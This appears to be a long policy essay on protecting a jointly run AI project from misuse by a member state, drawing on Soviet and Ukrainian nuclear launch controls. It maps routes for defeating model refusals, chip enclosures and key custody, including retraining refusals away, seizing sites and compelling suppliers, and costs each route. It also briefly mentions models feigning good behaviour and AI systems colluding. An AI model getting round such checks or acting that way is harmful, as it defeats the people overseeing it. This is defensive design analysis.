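The designers built Kazbek to respond to a surprise attack from abroad. All three officials served the same state, and two of them led the same armed forces, so one coup could reach all the briefcases. The founders of an AI project would be safer in this respect, since a coup in one country should give the plotters only one share of the key. That protection would disappear if several governments stored their shares with the same contractor or in the same building.

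The Soviet system also had ways around the briefcases. In a crisis, the leaders would have moved to a command post that could issue the permission codes without the briefcases. De Andreis and Calogero mention reports of spare sets of keys. Backups make a weapon more dependable in war, but each one gives a usurper another way to take control of it. An AI project would need spare key shares in case of fire or equipment failure, and each spare should be as hard to use as the original.

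Missile crews worked under additional checks. At least three people had to take part in a launch from a control centre, and the system automatically reported any unauthorised attempt to a command post near Moscow, which could deactivate the missiles. These checks would have helped against a rebellious crew, but a crew that received valid codes from Moscow would have had no technical way to tell whether the sender had seized power.

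In November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union broke up, a group of Harvard researchers quoted by De Andreis and Calogero doubted that Soviet engineers had built in specific safeguards against revolution and the secession of republics.

### Ukraine's missiles and Moscow's codes

Ukraine became host to what amounted to the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, count 176 long-range missiles with 1,240 warheads, along with 44 bombers and their nuclear cruise missiles. Ukraine's territory also held almost 2,900 tactical weapons, meant for shorter-range use in battle.

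In December 1991 Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed that their leaders would decide jointly whether to use the former Soviet strategic weapons, and arranged a telephone link for making those decisions. But the authority to launch lay with Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, and Marshal Yevgeniy Shaposhnikov, who commanded the new joint forces. Yeltsin then allegedly issued a secret decree that let him order a strike in an emergency without consulting the others. The evidence for the decree is a remark that Kazakhstan's president made to the French foreign minister in January 1992.

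De Andreis and Calogero report that the three other leaders asked for a key to the weapons on their territory but did not get one. The leaders could still have obstructed a launch by crude means, such as parking a truck on the roof of a missile silo.

Ukraine's leaders wanted something more dependable, which they called a "blocking button". In April 1992 the head of a Ukrainian company that designed missile guidance systems told them nobody could add one to the control system without Russia's consent. By September President Leonid Kravchuk had arranged to exchange codes with the general who commanded the missile forces in Ukraine. Sinovets and Budjeryn found no sign that any device backed up this procedure. If Moscow had ordered a launch, Kravchuk's veto would have depended on whether the general called him first.

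Other officers had already shown that such loyalty was uncertain. In February 1992, six bombers left a base in Ukraine, supposedly for a training exercise, and stayed in Russia permanently.

The joint command lasted only until June 1993. Russia's defence minister objected to leaving control of nuclear weapons with the Commonwealth of Independent States, the association that had replaced the Soviet Union, because it was not a state. Russia returned to the old three-briefcase system. The smaller founders of an AI project could be in Ukraine's position if the treaty promised them a joint decision but the largest member ran the equipment that carried it out.

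The tactical weapons probably had the weakest locks. De Andreis and Calogero cite a Russian source who said that some older warheads had unreliable mechanical locks or none. Russia was already moving the tactical weapons out of Ukraine when Kravchuk halted the transfers in early 1992, complaining that Ukraine could not verify that Russia was destroying them. The two presidents agreed in April to let Ukrainian representatives observe the destruction, and the transfers finished before the July deadline.

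### How hard it would have been to take control

People who studied the strategic weapons disagreed about how much Moscow's codes protected them. Sinovets and Budjeryn collected most of these estimates, and *Denuclearization Again* (Budjeryn and Sinovets, 2018) added the one for uranium enrichment.

| What Ukraine would have had to do | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain the ability to launch | 6 to 18 months | Analysts writing in 1993 |
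| Get past the locks on the cruise missiles | The locks were "just gimmicks designed to buy time" | Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command |
| Put together a first nuclear force | Relatively small initial cost | Blair |
| Make centrifuges and enrich uranium | 5 to 7 years | Ukrainian scientists, 1993 |
| Build a missile control system, an enrichment plant and a warhead factory | $3 billion | Ukraine's space agency, 1993 |
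| Reprocess material from expired warheads | $400 million to $500 million a year | Ukraine's foreign ministry, 1993 |

The estimates conflict less than they appear to, because Blair was mainly judging how soon Ukraine could use the weapons it already had, while the Ukrainian agencies were working out how to maintain an arsenal for decades. Even the short-term option had serious drawbacks. The 46 missiles that Ukraine could maintain itself had a minimum range of 2,700 kilometres, too long for targets in European Russia. The other 130 could probably have hit Moscow, but their fuel was highly toxic and their service life was due to end in 1998.

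Sinovets and Budjeryn conclude that Ukraine had much more technical capacity than people usually assume, and that it gave up the weapons because hardly any of its leaders saw them as a way to deter Russia. Kravchuk could not accept the idea of carrying out a nuclear threat, and the General Staff was never ordered to study how to take operational control. The leaders mainly wanted to use the weapons to get money and security guarantees. They also wanted Ukraine to become a respected European democracy, and they feared sanctions and the loss of Russian fuel for their nuclear power stations.

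The dates support this argument. About 25 months passed between the joint-decision agreement and the deal Ukraine signed with Russia and the United States in January 1994. Even on the longest estimate, Ukraine could have gained launch control in that time if it had started at once.

But motive and difficulty are hard to separate. Leaders may lose interest in a weapon partly because it would cost billions of dollars and bring sanctions. Some of the evidence comes from interviews conducted more than twenty years later, and many government records remain secret. Budjeryn (2022) compared Ukraine with Belarus and Kazakhstan, and also gives weight to domestic political structures and American leadership. The codes probably helped by denying Ukraine an immediate, cheap way to use the weapons while its leaders were still deciding what they wanted.

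A host's motives can change. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, support among Ukrainians for becoming a nuclear state again rose to 49.3%, from a previous high of 33% in 1994, but the warheads had been gone for years. An AI project should likewise move dangerous models away from a host while relations are good, because the host may refuse to let them go once it has a reason to keep them.

The founders of an AI project can also reduce a member's motive to seize a site. Ukraine received compensation for the nuclear material in its warheads, along with security assurances that Russia later broke. A member of an AI project would have less reason to seize a site if the treaty guaranteed it a share of the computing power and it trusted the others to honour that. Automatic erasure of the keys would reduce the motive further, since troops who broke in would be unable to run the model.

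The delays in these cases would have allowed different responses. A lock that held for two to four hours might have helped if American troops were close enough to recover the warhead. A delay of six to 18 months would have left time for negotiations, sanctions and offers of money. If nine governments needed a day to agree on a response, a four-hour lock on their AI system would probably be too short, even if it worked as designed.

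### Where the comparison breaks

Once Ukraine handed over its warheads, it no longer had them, and observers could count them as they left. A member that returned a stolen copy of an AI model could keep another, and it could not convincingly prove that it had deleted every copy. The other members therefore have to prevent the first readable copy from getting out, because they can't negotiate its return as the United States and Russia did with Ukraine's weapons.

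A stolen model also needs far less upkeep than a warhead. Ukraine depended on Russia to service its warheads, which would have reached the end of their service life within five to ten years. Model weights do not decay, though they lose value as developers release better models. Even then, an older model may still be good enough to break into a port's network.

Removing a trained refusal may also take much less time than rebuilding a weapon's controls. Retraining even a frontier model would probably take far less than six months, the lowest estimate for Ukraine.

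The motive to steal a model would probably be stronger too. Kravchuk recoiled from nuclear weapons because using them would have been catastrophic and impossible to hide. A government could secretly use a stolen model every day, for ordinary research as well as cyber attacks, and its leaders might never feel they had done something terrible. Fear of sanctions would restrain them only if they expected to get caught.

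A state without the code can still take a locked warhead apart and reuse its nuclear material. Well-encrypted weights are useless without the key, even to a state laboratory with years to work on them. But an AI model does nothing useful until someone decrypts it, whereas a nuclear weapon can deter an enemy while it stays locked.

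## Checking whether one cause could defeat several checks

The members could combine a trained refusal, protected chips and divided custody, so that a breach would require more than one failure. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) quotes the American nuclear regulator's version of this principle, known as *defence in depth*: "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon".

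Extra layers of protection help only if they fail for different reasons. Ee and colleagues describe an accident over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up in flight and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms, and the accident defeated three of them. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, which left a single low-voltage switch to prevent a nuclear explosion.

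A *shared cause* is a single event or power that makes several checks fail together. To find shared causes in a joint AI project, the designers can list the routes a member might take to use the AI alone, mark which checks each route defeats, and then look for an event or power that would cause several of those failures.

### The seven routes against the three checks

The table below assumes a strong version of each check. The model refuses unapproved acts, the chips run only an approved package and need short-term licences from several members, and six of the nine founders must combine their shares to decrypt the weights. Nobody sells such chips yet, so the chip check in the middle column would be much weaker for a project that started today. "Not in the way" means that the check doesn't apply to that route.

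| Route | Model-level check | Chip-level check | Custody check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Instruct the model through ordinary access | Can fail | Not in the way | Not in the way |
| 2. Retrain it | Fails | Blocks the retrained model on the project's chips | Holds if training needs several members' approval |
| 3. Copy the weights | Fails if the copy is readable | Holds while readable weights stay inside the enclosures | Fails |
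| 4. Seize the data centre | Weaker | Holds until the host opens a chip | Fails on site, but keys abroad survive |
| 5. Tamper with the chips or use others | Fails once the weights are out | Fails | Holds only if it keeps the member away from the chips and weights |
| 6. Compel people by law | Fails if the developer obeys | Weaker if the chip maker obeys | Fails for people and keys under that law |
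| 7. Build or obtain another model | Not in the way | Limits training on controlled chips | Not in the way |

Only one of the three checks, the model's refusal, can block Route 1, in which an official logs in and lies about the purpose of a request. The chip and custody checks don't block it because the approved model is running on approved chips in a properly guarded building. The only other safeguard is whoever reads the logs.

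Copying the weights defeats all three checks if the copy is readable, but an encrypted copy is useless without six shares of the key.

After a seizure, the refusal is still in the weights, but the host controls the login system and can pose as any member. The machines stop once the chips' licence expires, but the host still has them and can take as long as it wants to open one.

The entries for route 6 depend mainly on where people live and where companies operate. A well-designed lock gives little more protection than a badly designed one if the only engineers who can open it all have to obey one government.

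The trained refusal is the only check that can stop a dishonest request from an authorised user, but no row has a clear "holds" for it. Route 7 avoids all three checks unless the member uses the project's chips for training.

### Dependence and shared causes

One check can *depend* on another, which is different from sharing a cause of failure with it. A reviewer can find a dependence by supposing that one check has failed while everything else is intact, then asking whether the remaining checks still work.

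The model's trained refusal depends on the chips and custody arrangements to keep the weights unaltered, so if those fail, the refusal can't be relied on either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. The researchers used OpenAI's retraining service and never had the weights, so the refusal depended on who could use that service and for what. A second refusal, trained separately, would not have helped if the same retraining could remove both.

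Chip rules depend on the institutions that sign them, because the guarantee processor enforces any rules that carry valid signatures. If one government obtained enough of the others' signing keys, every chip would enforce that government's rules while still working as designed.

Chips and custody also depend on each other. While a model is running, only the enclosure keeps its weights unreadable, so custody relies on the chips. The enclosure may hold only against someone with limited time, so the chips rely on the guards. This arrangement is reasonable against a thief, who would have to get past the guards and then work quickly, but a host could dismiss the guards and take as long as it needed to work on the enclosure.

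One cause can defeat several checks even when none of them relies on another. Canada's share of the decryption key doesn't rely on Germany's, but if both governments keep their shares in the same brand of security device, one flaw could expose both. The three Soviet nuclear briefcases didn't rely on each other either, but the coup of August 1991 may have put them all within one general's reach.

The two cases need different remedies. If several checks depend on one other check, the members should strengthen that one and stop counting the rest as separate protection. If the same cause could defeat several checks, strengthening any of them may achieve little, and the members should change at least one so that this cause can't defeat it.

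### Territory

A host's police can reach the building, the chips and probably most of the staff, and this one power makes routes 3, 4 and 5 much easier.

Aarne and Petrie list three ways to compromise protected chips: corrupting their manufacture, diverting them to a secret site, or tampering with them inside a known data centre. Most members would need smugglers or bribed employees for the last two, but a host could use its own officials and tell foreign staff to stay at home while those officials worked.

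Aarne and Petrie suggest that each chip keep a log of when it has power, and that its owner have to explain any gaps to inspectors. This would make it harder to switch a chip off and tamper with it unnoticed. A host could blame a long gap on maintenance, but an outage affecting only eight chips out of thousands would look odd. The logs help only if the host lets the inspectors in.

Seizing a site in Virginia would not give the United States the key shares held in Tokyo or The Hague, or the other members' signatures on the next licence. A host state is in its strongest position just after a licence renewal, when the weights are already in the chips and the licence has the most time left. Short licences therefore protect against seizure by the host better than another layer of locks at the same site.

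Territory is also the easiest shared cause to find, since anyone can count what lies inside a state's borders. Under the Intelsat for AGI plan, half the computing power would be in the United States.

### Law

A government's legal power can reach beyond its territory. If an American company ran the project's site in Japan, for example, its managers would still have to consider what American law required of them. American law could reach the developer, the main chip designer and half the data centres, so one government could put pressure on all three checks without sending troops.

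The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gives some idea of how such pressure works. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. After negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors on Pentagon work.

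The Pentagon relied on two designations with different legal bases, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence that they are hostile (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Anthropic also argued that the secretary had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse based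 this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

The case is evidence that a government can punish a developer for insisting on limits. The designation didn't require Anthropic to retrain Claude, so the case isn't evidence that a government can use this law to remove the limits. But if a company built a joint system and its own government asked it to weaken the rule, the company would know what had happened to Anthropic. Some companies would probably give in before any court heard their case.

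The split between the courts should also worry the other founders. The August ruling would have reassured them for only a few weeks, until they learned that the government had another statute to use. About nine months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat in February, the dispute was still in court. A host might need only hours to misuse a running model, so the right to sue is mainly useful for repairing damage afterwards.

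This designation was public. If a government instead secretly ordered a developer to retrain a model and a chip maker to help bypass the controls, the other members might see no sign that two of their checks had failed. They could ask each company to certify regularly that it had received no such order, but the order might forbid the company to stop certifying.

### Common suppliers and designers

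If the same company's security chip protects the members' signing keys, their shares of the decryption key and the guarantee processors in the data centres, one flaw in the chip's design could compromise them all, even if each device is in a different country with its own laws and guards.

This kind of flaw might be deliberate. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Anyone who adopts a weak standard gets the same weakness, wherever they install it.

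The obvious remedy is to have separate teams build each part, on the theory that they will make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested this theory. Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile system and told them not to discuss it with each other. The students produced 27 programs, and the researchers ran each on a million random test cases.

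Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, more than one programmer remembered only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Working at different universities didn't prevent shared faults, since every one that the researchers had analysed by then involved programs from both. They suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working independently make mistakes in the same places.

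In the experiment, students wrote programs of at most about 1,000 lines to solve a single problem. Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would extend to other programs, and they did not conclude that separate versions were useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers, which is probably closer to how a new project would write its software. Five agent systems produced 48 working programs in three programming languages. Joint failures occurred on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

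Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every group of three and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The founders might therefore run three separately written programs for checking approvals and act only when all three agree.

The three programs are likely to protect less well against a determined member than against an accident. Both experiments used random inputs, which rarely trigger a shared fault, but a determined member would search for one. If all three programs failed to check whether the members had withdrawn an approval, they would accept a withdrawn approval every time that member used it.

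Hiring different companies may not make the checks independent if the companies all use similar AI. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that two firms with different managers, budgets and engineers can still share blind spots because they license the same model or use models trained on the same public code. Ghanem treats the full claim, that AI systems which write, defend and attack software will all fail together, as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured.

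Ghanem also proposes a test that the founders could use. They would plant flaws in some software and measure how often a reviewer missed them, then measure how often the same reviewer missed flaws the developer had introduced. If the reviewer missed the developer's flaws more often, the developer and reviewer together would let more flaws through than their separate records suggested.

### Several training methods with the same weaknesses

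A developer could also try to create depth within the model by training the refusal in several ways. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether such methods would fail under the same conditions. They compared seven:

- training on people's ratings of the model's answers;
- training on another AI's ratings;
- having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model;
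- having two AIs debate before a human judge;
- changing the model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty;
- having people break tasks into parts for AIs, then training new models on the results;
- building a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict but not pursue goals.

They then judged which of seven conditions could make each method fail.

| Condition | Methods it could defeat |
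|---|---|
| The training carries over badly to new situations | 6 |
| AI abilities grow extremely high or jump suddenly | 4, with 1 unclear |
| The model learns early to feign good behaviour | 4 |
| Narrow retraining causes misbehaviour in many other areas | 4 |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | 4 |
| AI systems collude with each other | 3, with 1 unclear |
| Developers are unwilling to pay for the method | 2, with 1 unclear |

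The cheap methods overlapped most: training on human ratings, training on AI ratings and using a weaker supervisor shared five of the seven conditions. They also fit most easily into how companies already build models, so a developer would be likely to use them for the joint refusal. Adding a different kind of method would probably help more than combining these. Dung and Mai think debate and changes to internal representations complement each other well, although nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model.

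Their analysis, which they call exploratory, consists of reasoned judgements. They did not run the methods against each other. In one case their table contradicts their text, listing the task-splitting method as unaffected by deception and collusion when they write that both could affect it.

Dung and Mai were also considering models that might misbehave on their own, and they left monitoring and governance out of the comparison. For a joint project, the most important condition is that a state retrains the model until it obeys, which they did not list separately. None of the seven methods is likely to survive such retraining, so even with all seven in use, the model's refusal would still depend on the checks in the chips and the custody arrangements.

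### The AI as a tool against the other checks

A member that unlocked one copy of the model could use it against the checks that still worked. The member could use the copy to search for flaws in the software that protects the keys, or to write convincing false messages to the officials who hold them. The chips and the custody arrangements therefore depend partly on the model staying locked, which in turn depends on them.

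Current models have relevant hacking skills. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. However, the testers had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and a setup error gave a head start.

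Attacking a company network is different from attacking a sealed chip or a divided key. Some parts of the arrangement would withstand an attacker of any intelligence. For example, five shares of a six-share key reveal nothing about the key. The members' signatures and the encryption on the weights are less certain to hold, because they depend on problems that nobody has yet found a fast way to solve. The devices and people holding the shares are probably the weakest part.

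The other members would have the same model and far more chips, and the joint rule would not stop them from using the model for defence. Before putting a new model into service, they could have it spend several weeks attacking copies of the chips, key devices and approval programs that would guard it. Without this testing, they would be relying on checks that were strong enough for the previous model but might not be for the new one.

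### Rival builders, separate staffs and keys abroad

Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways for states that distrust each other to share the work of protecting chips. Two blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless unless the other had a matching one. The mechanism that compares the outputs also needs protection, so the blocs could seal it in two nested enclosures, with each bloc building one.

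Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips. Each would then have a good reason to make the enclosures hard to open. Aarne and Petrie don't think this exchange would work for guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

They expect the duplicate parts to be affordable if the security hardware costs little compared with the AI chip, for example if duplication raises the overhead from 5% to 10%. States outside both blocs could also trust the result if they believed the blocs would not collude.

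The idea is harder to apply to the Intelsat for AGI plan, whose nine founders are all friendly with the United States. The most useful division would be between the United States, as the main host, and everyone else. A group that included Japan, Germany, South Korea and the Netherlands could build the enclosures for chips in the United States, while American firms built those for chips abroad. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence closely with the United States, so the founders might not want them to be the only other builders.

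Using rival builders protects mainly against deliberate backdoors. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that two honest teams might misread the same difficult passage in the specification. Their processors would then make the same mistake, so the outputs would match and the device would keep running. The host would still have the chips in its own buildings. Using two processors also gives either bloc a way to stop the machines, since a faulty or sabotaged part would trigger the lockdown.

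Production needs similar protection. Aarne and Petrie propose that someone other than the manufacturer should test every guarantee processor, and that chips should be randomly assigned to testing sites and customers so that a state that had corrupted one batch could not be sure of receiving it. Representatives of each bloc would watch the factory, and the members would pay outside teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to break the process.

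Separate staffs would limit what one bribe or arrest could achieve. Nobody who handles the weights should also hold part of a member's key or inspect the chips. Separate suppliers, preferably under different legal systems, would limit the damage from one design flaw or government order. But if breaking into any one supplier is enough to defeat a check, using three is worse than using one, because an attacker has more targets to try. Extra suppliers make a check safer only if an attacker has to break into several of them to defeat it.

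Keeping keys outside the host is the cheapest of these measures and probably the most effective against a seizure. The host should hold no more than its own share of the decryption key and should not be able to sign a new licence alone. The same limits should apply to spare shares.

| Measure | Territory | Law | Suppliers and designers | An unlocked AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival blocs build each other's protection | Remains | Smaller, because one government cannot order a backdoor in every part | Smaller, but a shared specification remains | Slightly smaller, because there are more designs to defeat |
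| Separate staffs and suppliers | Smaller for secret theft, unchanged for open seizure | Smaller if they are under different legal systems | Smaller, unless they use the same AI tools | Slightly smaller |
| Keys and licences outside the host | Removed for stored weights, but not for running ones | Removed for stored weights, if no foreign holder obeys the host | Remains if every member uses the same device | Remains for the devices and people holding keys |

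The most important gap is that keys held abroad can't protect a model while it is running on a host's territory. Controlled deployment would cover this gap if the enclosures held, so the members would rely heavily on the enclosures, which are the part of the arrangement that engineers have developed least.

None of these measures affects an official who misleads the model through an ordinary account, or a government that downloads somebody else's model. The members would need better refusals and faster log reviews to counter the official, and they could do little about the download.

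The founders should repeat the procedure whenever a contractor, a site or a law changes. Two suppliers that were separate when the treaty was signed might later merge, or one might move its engineers to the host country. The table of routes would look the same, but one government could now give orders to both.

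## Calculating how much protection the combined checks give

Separating the checks makes a joint failure less likely, but the founders still need to know how much protection they have. That depends on how often checks fail by chance, how hard it is for a member to get round them by the easiest route, how quickly the other members respond, and whether a different model could do the job just as well. Nobody has measured how often these checks fail or what it would cost a state to defeat them, so the probabilities, costs and delays below are illustrative unless a source is named.

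### Failures by chance

Suppose a breach requires the model's refusal, the chip rules and the custody arrangements all to fail in the same crisis, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of a breach is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. If whatever defeats one check always defeats the other two, the chance is 10%, and the members might as well have only one check. The difference grows with the number of checks. Dung and Mai calculate that ten techniques with the same 10% failure rate would all fail together once in ten billion times if they were independent, and once in ten if they were perfectly correlated.

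Most real systems fall in between, and engineers often describe them with a *beta factor*, the fraction of each part's failures that come from events which disable the whole group. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta factor is still the default way to model shared failures in IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems.

Let p be each check's chance of failing and β the beta factor. A shared cause then defeats all three checks with probability βp. Each check also fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β)p, and all three must do so at once to allow a breach. The total is approximately

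βp + ((1 − β)p)³.

If a fifth of each check's failures come from a shared cause, this gives

0.02 + 0.08³ ≈ 0.0205,

or about 2.05%. That is twenty times the figure for independent checks, and the shared cause accounts for almost all of it.

| Fraction of failures with a shared cause | Chance that all three checks fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 0.20% |
| 5% | 0.59% |
| 10% | 1.07% |
| 20% | 2.05% |
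| 50% | 5.01% |
| 100% | 10.00% |

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* puts typical beta factors at 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and higher for parts that share an environment, a design or maintenance. It calls 20% "poorly separated". A joint project could easily exceed 20%, because so much of it could be in one host's territory or under its law.

The founders can also use the formula to decide what to improve. Halving each check's chance of failing independently would reduce the chance of a breach only from 2.05% to 2.01%. Adding a fourth check exposed to the same shared cause would reduce it to 2.00%. Halving the chance of the shared cause instead would reduce it to 1.05%.

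Preventing a shared cause from reaching all three checks also helps. If each pair of checks has a 1% chance of failing together and each check has an 8% chance of failing alone, each check still fails about 10% of the time, but all three fail together only about 0.3% of the time. However, testing the checks in pairs would not fully show how the whole arrangement fails. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compared several models of a 30-part system in which every pair of parts had the same 20% beta factor. The average number of parts lost in the first failure ranged from 1.24 to 6, depending on the model.

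These calculations include only the causes that somebody has thought of. In September 2008 an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The flow was substantially greater than in the worst credible accident that an earlier risk analysis had considered (Sakharov 2026, *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*). The founders have no operating history to draw on, so they should distrust any calculation that puts the risk of a breach at a tiny fraction of a percent.

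### The cheapest route

A determined member will try to defeat the three checks rather than wait for them to fail by chance. Even if each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, about 700 attempts would give it even odds of succeeding at least once. It can also study the arrangement and choose the easiest way to get around it.

To allow for this, the founders can draw each route as a series of steps, in a diagram that security engineers call an *attack tree*, and estimate what each step would cost. The member needs only one route but must complete every step on it, so the protection equals the total cost of the steps on the cheapest route.

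The table below calculates the protection the combined checks give against a host that wants either to carry out a single unapproved break-in at a foreign port or to run thousands of AI agents in secret for a year. The costs are invented and in millions of dollars. Where a step has two costs, the lower one is for the break-in. Copying the weights costs nothing because every member already holds an encrypted copy.

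| Route | Steps and their costs | One break-in | A year of large-scale use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary access | Disguise the requests and get past the log reviewers (2 or 500) | 2 | 500 |
| 3. Copied weights | Get five more key shares (400); retrain the model and run it on other chips (5 or 300) | 405 | 700 |
| 4 and 5. Seizure and tampering | Take over the site (20); open an enclosure (100); retrain the model and run it on other chips (5 or 300) | 125 | 420 |
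| 4 and 6. Seizure and legal orders | Take over the site (20); make the chip maker open an enclosure (40); retrain the model and run it on other chips (5 or 300) | 65 | 360 |
| 7. Another model | Run it on other chips (5 or 300); make up for its weaker abilities (10 or 100) | 15 | 400 |

On these figures, the protection is worth $2 million against one break-in and $360 million against a year of large-scale use.

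A strong check adds no protection when the member has a cheaper way to avoid it. If the founders made the enclosures ten times as expensive to open, neither figure would change. The host would still lie to the model to get its break-in, and it would still order the chip maker to help if it wanted a year of use.

Better refusals and log reviews would help more against the break-in. If they raised the cost of disguising the requests from $2 million to $50 million, the protection would rise only to $15 million, because the host would switch to another model. Against large-scale use, the founders could divide the work among suppliers so that no single government could order an enclosure open. Even if that raised the cost of the legal route by hundreds of millions of dollars, the protection would stop at $400 million, again because the host would switch models.

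Steps that several routes share are good places to spend money. If taking over the site cost $30 million more, both seizure routes would cost $30 million more, and the protection against large-scale use would rise by the same amount.

The risk of getting caught also adds to the host's expected cost. If disguising the requests carried a 30% chance of discovery, and the other members would respond with sanctions that cost the host $200 million, the route would cost it another $60 million on average. Log reviews can therefore deter a break-in even if the reviewers usually find out too late to prevent it, but only if the host believes the sanctions will follow.

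### Delay against response time

Costs matter less to a government that thinks its survival is at stake, so the founders also need to know how long each route takes. That time is the sum of the delays if each step has to finish before the next begins, or the longest delay if the steps can all run at the same time.

Suppose a host wants to extract the weights from a running site. It needs 120 days to practise opening identical chips and 60 days to assemble a server room outside the scheme. It can do both at once, so its preparations take 120 days. After that, the steps have to follow one another:

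- taking over the site: two hours
- opening an enclosure: five days
- retraining the model: one day
- breaking into the port: two days

The whole plan takes about 128 days, but the other members may notice nothing until the host takes over the site. In that case, only the last eight days count as delay. If the others need a day to confirm the seizure, two to agree on a response and one to carry it out, they have four days to spare.

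The host can shorten this time by giving one enclosure to each of eight laboratories and using whichever is opened first. Because the host needs only one success, the founders should base their estimate on how long a lucky attempt would take.

A quiet theft is harder to time because no alarm goes off. If the host removes one chip and blames a fault, the others may find out only at the next inspection. To be sure of responding in time, they need

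inspection interval + response time < delay.

With a delay of eight days and a response time of four, inspectors would have to visit at least every four days, so weekly visits could be too late.

Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that inspectors can decide how often to visit a state based on its *breakout time*, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The paper argues that AI has no good equivalent, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and nobody fully understands how training translates into performance. Computations also leave no physical traces for inspectors to find.

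The founders have a somewhat easier problem, because the model they are guarding already exists and they can list the steps needed to steal it. But better AI could shorten those steps. If a new model helped the host open an enclosure in one day instead of five, the delay would fall to four days, and the others would have no margin even with continuous inspection. The founders should recalculate the delay with each new model.

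An official who misleads the model through an ordinary account faces almost no delay. The break-in might be over within hours, so only an automatic response, such as suspending the account when the model reports a suspicious request, is likely to stop it.

#### What the others could do in time

Being early enough helps only if the other members have a response that works. The times here are rough estimates.

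| Response | Time to take effect | What it can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the power and erasing the keys automatically | Seconds to minutes | Use of the model at that site, unless the weights have already left |
| Refusing to renew the chips' licences | Up to one licence period | Use of the project's chips |
| Withholding new chips and chip-making equipment | Months to years | Growth in large-scale use, and training a successor |
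| Sanctions or other retaliation | Days to years | Nothing directly, though the member might back down |

By the fourth day of the example, the other members have decided what to do, but the host holds the building and is a day or two away from opening an enclosure. Refusing to renew the licences won't stop the host, because it plans to use other chips. Withholding new chips will take too long to have an effect. Unless the keys were erased when the host's troops entered the building, the other members can only threaten the host or attack it.

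The physicists at CERN, which runs the collider, also need to act quickly. Sakharov describes a dedicated safety system on one of the main detectors that can shut down equipment automatically, whatever the ordinary control system is doing. The founders could copy this separation, because if the host's own software decided when to erase the keys, the host could switch that function off before sending in its troops.

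In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a strategy based on retaliation, which they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*. They argue that fear of sabotage would deter states from trying to gain sole control of superhuman AI. A state that tried would expect its rivals to start by hacking the project and, if nothing else worked, to bomb its data centres.

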